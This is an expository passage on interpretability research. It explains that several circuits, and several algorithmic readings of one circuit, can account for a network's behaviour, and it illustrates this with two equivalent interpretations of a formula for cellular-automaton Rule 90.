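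A circuit that explains a network's behaviour may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed the usual causal tests, in which researchers change part of the network and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

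One of the formulas for Rule 90 shows how this can happen:

max(*l* + *r*, 0) − 2 max(*l* + *r* − 1, 0).

One person might say that the network adds two binary digits: the part of the formula before the minus sign counts the live neighbours, and the rest subtracts 2 when there is a digit to carry. Another might say that it computes "at least one is live" and subtracts "both are live". The count minus half of the last term gives "at least one", and the other half gives "both". Both accounts give the right output in all four cases and match their intermediate steps to definite quantities in the network, so they differ only over which quantities are the real steps.

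This formula is short enough to see that the accounts are equivalent, so nobody needs to choose between them. In a larger network, different accounts may make different predictions about untested inputs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can get different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis. More experiments can eliminate some of the candidates, but several remained in Méloux and colleagues' networks even though the researchers could test every possible input.
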